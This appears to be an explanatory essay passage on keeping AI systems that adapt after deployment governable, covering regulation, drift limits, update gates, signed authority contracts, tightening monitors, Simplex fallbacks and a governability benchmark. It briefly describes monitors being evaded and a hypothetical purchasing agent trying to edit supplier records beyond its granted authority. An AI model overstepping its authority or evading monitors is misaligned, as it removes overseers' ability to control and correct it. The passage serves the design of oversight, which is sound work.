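Critics argue that all rules of this kind wrongly assume a system stays the same after approval. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a checkpoint model, in which a regulator assesses a product, approves it and then presumes it complies until something goes visibly wrong. It argues that AI systems "do not behave as a stable object". Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, make a similar argument about EU device law, which applies to medical AI alongside the AI Act. An update can count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

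In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to EU device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, which is often impossible for innovative devices. They see no provision for models that learn continuously or for agents that consult changing databases. One of them works for Philips, a medical device maker that would benefit from more flexible rules, but the FDA's patient monitor illustrates the same limit. Its new ability to predict instability was outside the plan because nobody had expected it.

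*A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that the authorities in China and Japan tend to approve locked versions of medical AI, which do not change after approval. The evidence behind the approval therefore continues to apply, at least until patients and treatments change.

These rules already deal with part of the problem the critics raise. A regulator that approves a change plan approves a process as well as a product. Each version is compared with the original, which limits creep, and the EU's monitoring duty applies even if nobody identifies a particular change. Article 3(23) of the Act also contains a definition of "substantial" modification, so TRENDS Research's claim that the Act leaves it to the provider to determine what is "substantial" is too strong. However, the provider applies that definition to its own product and has a financial interest in the answer.

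This reply works well for a device with one job and a few measurable goals. It is weaker for the hiring agent, which might write 150 notes a month on subjects that nobody listed beforehand. Instead of listing what the agent may learn, the provider could let it learn anything that kept its accuracy above a fixed level for every group of applicants, and test this every month. The FDA's suggestion of boundaries for automatic updates is similar, but the agency also wants the planned changes to be few, specific and testable. The AI Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be, so a provider might write one so broad that no later change counts as unplanned. Approval of such a plan would mean very little, but too narrow a plan would prevent the agent from learning much that is useful.

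Good definitions also achieve little if nobody monitors the systems. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small companies, monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the logs an overseer needs may belong to another company, because one agent can combine a model, a memory and tools from different suppliers. Their open research questions include when a single certification is enough, who should watch for drift, and who has the authority to suspend an approval.

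None of the four regimes requires anyone to approve what the purchasing agent learns. The company has no regulator's list of permitted changes to rely on. If it wants to limit how far the agent may change before being retested, it has to set that limit itself or negotiate one with the supplier.

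## Ways to keep an adapting system governable

To limit how far the purchasing agent may change, the company first has to measure change. Marín and Chaudhary do this by comparing the recent mix of an agent's decisions with a reference mix:

drift = Σ *p*(*k*) × log₂(*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*))

Here *q*(*k*) is the share of outcome *k* in the reference period and *p*(*k*) is its share in the recent window. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now in bits. Suppose that in January the agent approved 90% of invoices, queried 8% and rejected 2%. Over the last 300 invoices the shares were 96%, 3% and 1%, which gives a drift of 0.037 bits.

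Marín and Chaudhary set the limit by simulating 5,000 windows from an unchanged agent and choosing a level that chance alone rarely exceeds. For 300 invoices and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit is about 0.026 bits, so the agent has crossed it. Their design blocks the action when an agent crosses the limit. The company could instead send every invoice to the clerk until the finance department has retested the agent.

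*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a suitable retest that a bank used for new lending models. Risk staff ran 100 existing client files through a model, and relationship managers compared its recommendations with their own. The bank approved the model only once it understood why the managers and the model disagreed, and it repeated the sample reviews after launch. By the 3/*n* rule, though, 100 files without a serious mistake show only that the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 3%.

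A drift limit misses any change that doesn't alter the mix of outcomes. If the agent pays one duplicate invoice and queries one genuine one, the shares of invoices paid and queried stay the same. Like any comparison with January, a drift limit also reacts to improvements. Every alarm takes someone's time, and Lanzolla and colleagues report that surges in alerts can overwhelm the people who review them, even at a firm as well staffed as Nasdaq.

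### A gate between learning and service

A drift limit responds after behaviour has changed, whereas a gate holds a change back until it has passed tests. For example, the purchasing agent could keep two notes files, a working copy it edits freely and a service copy it uses to pay invoices. As with the delivery vans, this counts as runtime adaptation only if notes move between the two files automatically.

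Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested an automatic gate on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. A new version of a skill goes through five stages, and a log records each one:

1. The gate checks that the robot's other software can still call the skill, that existing rules cover what it does, that it behaves much as before, and that the robot can recover if it fails.
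2. The skill runs in a sandbox with deliberate disturbances.
3. It runs in shadow mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the current version but controls nothing.
4. It goes into service if its results meet fixed thresholds.
5. A monitor watches it and restores the previous version if it misbehaves.

The recovery check catches a kind of fault that is easy to overlook. In one example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that examines single actions detects no fault. But the procedure for restoring the old version relies on that alignment check, so the robot is now harder to correct.

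The experiment compared the gate with installing every update immediately and with installing none. The table gives averages over 15 runs for the last of six rounds.

| | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Every update | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Updates through the gate | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

On these averages, the gate preserved about a quarter of the benefit of updating (1.9 of 7.4 points), although Qin and colleagues describe it as preserving most of the benefit. The runs varied so much that the 1.9-point gain and the apparent 5.5-point loss from the gate could each be due to chance, but the safety result is much clearer.

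In a separate test, the initial checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and let through all 18 good ones. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught the other six. Shadow running accounted for 40% of all detections, including every case of a skill that kept retrying erratically. When the researchers disturbed the sensors and motors after activation, rollback restored safe operation about 80% of the time.

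These figures come from simulation, and the researchers planted faults of the same four kinds that the gate checks for. Faults that nobody anticipated would probably get through more often. Rollback is also easier in a simulator, which can reset the arm instantly, than on a real arm, which might be holding something heavy.

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) uses a much simpler gate. A working copy of a neural network can change freely, even in its structure, but it replaces the serving version only if it scores strictly higher on recent labelled data that it never trained on. Xie claims safety only for operators who are honest, even if careless. A gate like this also cannot detect problems that its score doesn't measure. An improvement test with the same limitation let a feature-launching agent reach 81.7% false positives.

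For the purchasing agent, shadow running would take little extra work. The working copy could process each week's invoices without paying any, and the clerk would read only those the two copies handled differently. But if no duplicate courier invoice arrived that week, the February note would pass. The agent would also keep making the courier mistake until the correction passed the gate.

### Separating competence from authority

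A system can get better at its job without gaining permission to do anything new. Qin and colleagues build on this distinction in their July 2026 proposal for a "governable individual", an agent that may learn without limit but needs its operator's signature to widen its authority.

Before deployment, the operator writes a contract that sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which skills and kinds of memory it has, who may update it and how auditors can check it. A program turns the contract into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Learning doesn't change the fingerprint because the contract doesn't include the agent's weights or notes. A monitor outside the model intercepts each action and works out what the action would read, write, change or spend. The action proceeds only if the contract allows those effects.

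Suppose the purchasing agent's contract lets it read invoices and orders, write notes, and pay suppliers on an approved list up to €500 per invoice. In February it learns that the courier bills each delivery separately, and in March it proposes to pay the courier's second invoice of the day, for €180. The payment is within the limit and goes to an approved supplier, so the monitor allows and logs it without requiring anyone's sign-off.

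In May, payments to a printing firm start bouncing because the firm has changed banks. The agent finds the new account number at the bottom of each invoice and writes itself a note to copy such numbers into the supplier records. The payments would still be under €500, but the contract doesn't allow the agent to edit supplier records. The monitor blocks the edit and sends a request to the finance manager.

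The manager knows that fraudsters send invoices with changed account numbers, so she signs a narrower permission that lets the agent update an account number only after the clerk has confirmed it with the supplier by phone. Her signature changes the fingerprint and adds a dated entry to a log that nobody can rewrite. If a payment later goes wrong, an investigator can see what authority the agent had that day and who granted it. Deleting a rule also requires a signed record, so there is still evidence of a bad rule after it's removed.

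The agent can still use its authority badly within the boundary. April's duplicate payment would have gone through, because it was another €180 to a listed supplier. The company could add a rule that allows only one payment per delivery number, but someone would first have to think of it.

In a software testbed, monitors that traced what an action touched were much harder to evade than monitors that checked only the action's name. Qin and colleagues tested the tracing monitors separately from their robot software. They know of no demonstration that follows one agent through its whole service life, with and without these controls.

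### Monitors that only tighten

The signed contract stays as it is until a person changes it. Marín and Chaudhary propose a monitor that adjusts its own limits as it becomes less sure of the agent. It allows an action only if

*S* ≥ *B* + *ε*

*S* is an estimate, based on past behaviour, of the agent's capacity to act correctly. *B* is an estimate of unobserved risk, and *ε* is a safety margin. *B* has three parts: drift from the reference, unequal treatment of groups, and sequences of actions that are risky only in combination, such as payments that are each below an approval limit but together far exceed it.

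When these signs worsen, an automatic controller tightens the thresholds, and if it can't tighten them any further, it stops the agent. Only a person or a separate, slower learning process can loosen the thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary defend this asymmetry by arguing that someone can reverse a needless block, but nobody can take back leaked data or undo a fraudulent transaction once it has settled. However, their design partly works against this caution, because it penalizes the process that learns the thresholds twice as much for a needless block as for a missed anomaly.

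The paper illustrates the monitor with a credit agent and invented figures. Over 500 applications, the agent's rejection rate for a minority group rises from 12% to 38%, while its rate for everyone else stays at 12%. The monitor intervenes at application 300, when the gap is about 16 percentage points. An ordinary statistical test would have detected the problem at about application 408.

The same example reveals a weakness, which Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge. The monitor also combines drift, fairness and stability into one index and predicts when it will reach zero. At application 300 the index is 0.760 and is falling by 0.000624 per application, so the prediction is

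0.760 / 0.000624 ≈ 1,220 more applications

Without the intervention, the gap would pass its limit of 25 points after only 181. The prediction is so late because drift and stability are still healthy and keep the average up. A separate forecast for each measure would fix this. No one has measured how well the monitor performs in real use.

A monitor that can only tighten an agent's limits may also make the agent steadily less useful. After an unusual but harmless rush of invoices in December, the purchasing agent could still be sending half its work to the clerk in February. Marín and Chaudhary describe a worse loop for groups with little data, in which strict thresholds produce more blocks, the blocks look like more anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict thresholds. A controller that can't loosen its limits might reinforce that loop.

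### A simple controller in reserve

An agent handling invoices can simply stop, but a moving robot or an aircraft needs something to take over. Engineers use a design called Simplex, which pairs a capable controller that they can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor selects which one controls the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex as a way to test new controllers and update running ones safely.

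The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at speed *v*, its emergency braking slows it by *a*, and the monitor checks its surroundings every *t* seconds. If its speed is steady between checks, the monitor has to start braking when a person is no closer than

*v*² / (2*a*) + *v* × *t*

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared and ten checks a second, the stopping distance is 2.2 metres. If the robot learns to travel at 3 metres per second, the distance becomes 4.8 metres. The formula still holds because it depends on the brakes and the monitor, not on how the learned controller works. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the controller again after every change.

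*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers establish the simple controller's safety over a defined operating range, so the guarantee may not hold outside it. If they tested the brakes only on a dry floor and a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 4.2 metres to stop from its original speed and will start braking too late. The fallback can also share a fault with the system it protects. *GURU* (2026), which uses a rules engine to switch AI agents to verified methods, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy. Engineers usually guard against this by building the backup differently from the main system.

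Fallbacks also protect against only a narrow set of failures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most of them address problems such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A warehouse robot with such a fallback could avoid hitting anyone and still deliver parcels to the wrong shelves.

Switching to the simple controller may reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions a variant in which the simple controller passes some information to the complex one, which reduces unnecessary switches. Another approach, shielding, rejects or modifies individual unsafe actions and can leave the learned controller in charge.

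The purchasing agent's fallback could be a short program that pays only invoices that match an order line by line and sends the rest to the clerk. The company should also count how often the fallback takes over. A rising count could reveal drift even while results stay steady, much as the angle of the control wheel did on Flight 006. But many jobs have no safe, simple version. For example, nobody can write a short program and prove that it ranks job applicants fairly.

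### Scoring governability

*EmbodiedGovBench*, from the same group as the governable individual, tries to measure governability directly. Its seven dimensions are unauthorised actions, changing conditions, recovery from failure, rules that carry over to new settings, safe upgrades, response to human intervention, and complete records. The experiment covers 125 scenarios in a household simulator. For example, a robot looking for a mug might have only one place left to search, a cabinet it needs permission to open.

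The researchers compared a planner that had governance checks with three that had none. The governed planner scored 0.94 out of 1 for governance, and the others scored between 0.58 and 0.72. But the governed planner completed fewer of its tasks, 69.6% compared with 88% to 90% for the others.

Much of the 20-point gap in task completion between the governed planner and the simplest planner is misleading. Nearly half of it comes from scenarios where a person intervened, for instance by telling the robot to stop. In those scenarios, the governed planner completed 52% of tasks and the simplest planner 100%. But the simplest planner never detected an intervention, so some of the tasks counted as successes were ones a person had told it to abandon.

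The governance scores also need careful reading. The governed planner has a permission checker, a drift detector, a version checker and a logger, which closely match what the benchmark rewards. The researchers wrote the rules that define correct behaviour, and two of the other planners are simplified imitations of published systems. All four planners scored almost 1 for recovery, so that score doesn't distinguish between them. The ranking did stay the same under three different weightings. The benchmark changes a robot's skills or surroundings in the middle of a task, so it doesn't show the effects of months of learning. It also uses simulated human supervisors.

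### What each method offers

| Method | What it assures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift limit | Large changes in measured behaviour lead to a retest | Changes that leave the measure alone | Alarms, including for improvements |
| Gate and rollback | No update enters service untested | Faults that the tests don't trigger | Delay and lost improvements |
| Signed boundary | Authority widens only when a person agrees | Bad decisions within the boundary | Writing the contract and reviewing requests |
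| Tightening monitor | Limits don't loosen automatically in response to an alarm | Risks it doesn't estimate | Growing restriction |
| Verified fallback | Specified dangers stay out of reach in tested conditions | Other failures and untested conditions | Building the backup, and needless switches |
| No adaptation | Test results continue to describe the same system | Changes in the world | Repeated mistakes and lost improvements |

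### Objections

Qin and colleagues concede that people who have to sign too often will stop paying attention, and they suggest a lighter procedure for routine requests within limits agreed in advance. The risk is serious, since the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw and rejected even fewer as the requests mounted. It depends largely on how often the company requires a signature. If one in 50 of the purchasing agent's 150 monthly notes needs one, the finance manager gets three requests a month and can phone somebody about each. At one in three, she gets 50 and will probably start approving them without reading them.

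The company may also draw the boundary in the wrong place. A boundary that is too tight wastes much of the agent's value, while one that is too loose makes signatures meaningless. Qin and colleagues reply that a written contract at least makes the mistake visible and open to renegotiation. This works better for tight boundaries, because people complain about them, whereas nobody complains about a loose one until something goes wrong. Starting tight is therefore safer. Signed changes can also add up to authority creep, but the log preserves the first contract, so an annual review can compare the agent's current authority with what the company originally granted.

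A harder problem is that a monitor can't always determine what an action will do. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. Qin and colleagues therefore restrict the agent to a fixed set of actions whose effects a monitor can trace. This works for payments, but the effects of an email are much harder to trace. If the agent writes to a supplier that "we'd be happy to take the larger order", the monitor records a sent message, while the supplier may read it as a contract. The company could limit the agent to standard letters, but the agent could then no longer negotiate.

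### Whether to allow adaptation at all

These safeguards may remove so much of the benefit of adaptation that freezing the system would be simpler. In the robot-arm experiment, the frozen arm completed nearly as many tasks as the gated one, activated nothing unsafe and needed no gate. The comparison is somewhat biased against adaptation, because more than half of the proposed updates were deliberately faulty and the experiment lasted only six rounds. A frozen system also still needs a drift monitor, because its environment changes, and a fallback if it can hurt people.

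Whether the purchasing agent should adapt at runtime depends on how much a month's delay matters. The company could freeze the agent, collect the clerk's corrections and release a tested version every month. If the courier sends two same-day invoices a week, the clerk has to correct the same mistake about eight times before the next release, which might take half an hour. That is probably less work than running a gate or maintaining a signed contract. But if new suppliers arrive every day, each with its own habits, the corrections could take up most of the clerk's week, and the safeguards would be worth the effort. Some systems, such as the flight controls of a damaged aircraft, can't wait for a release to adapt, so designers need a fallback that works during operation.
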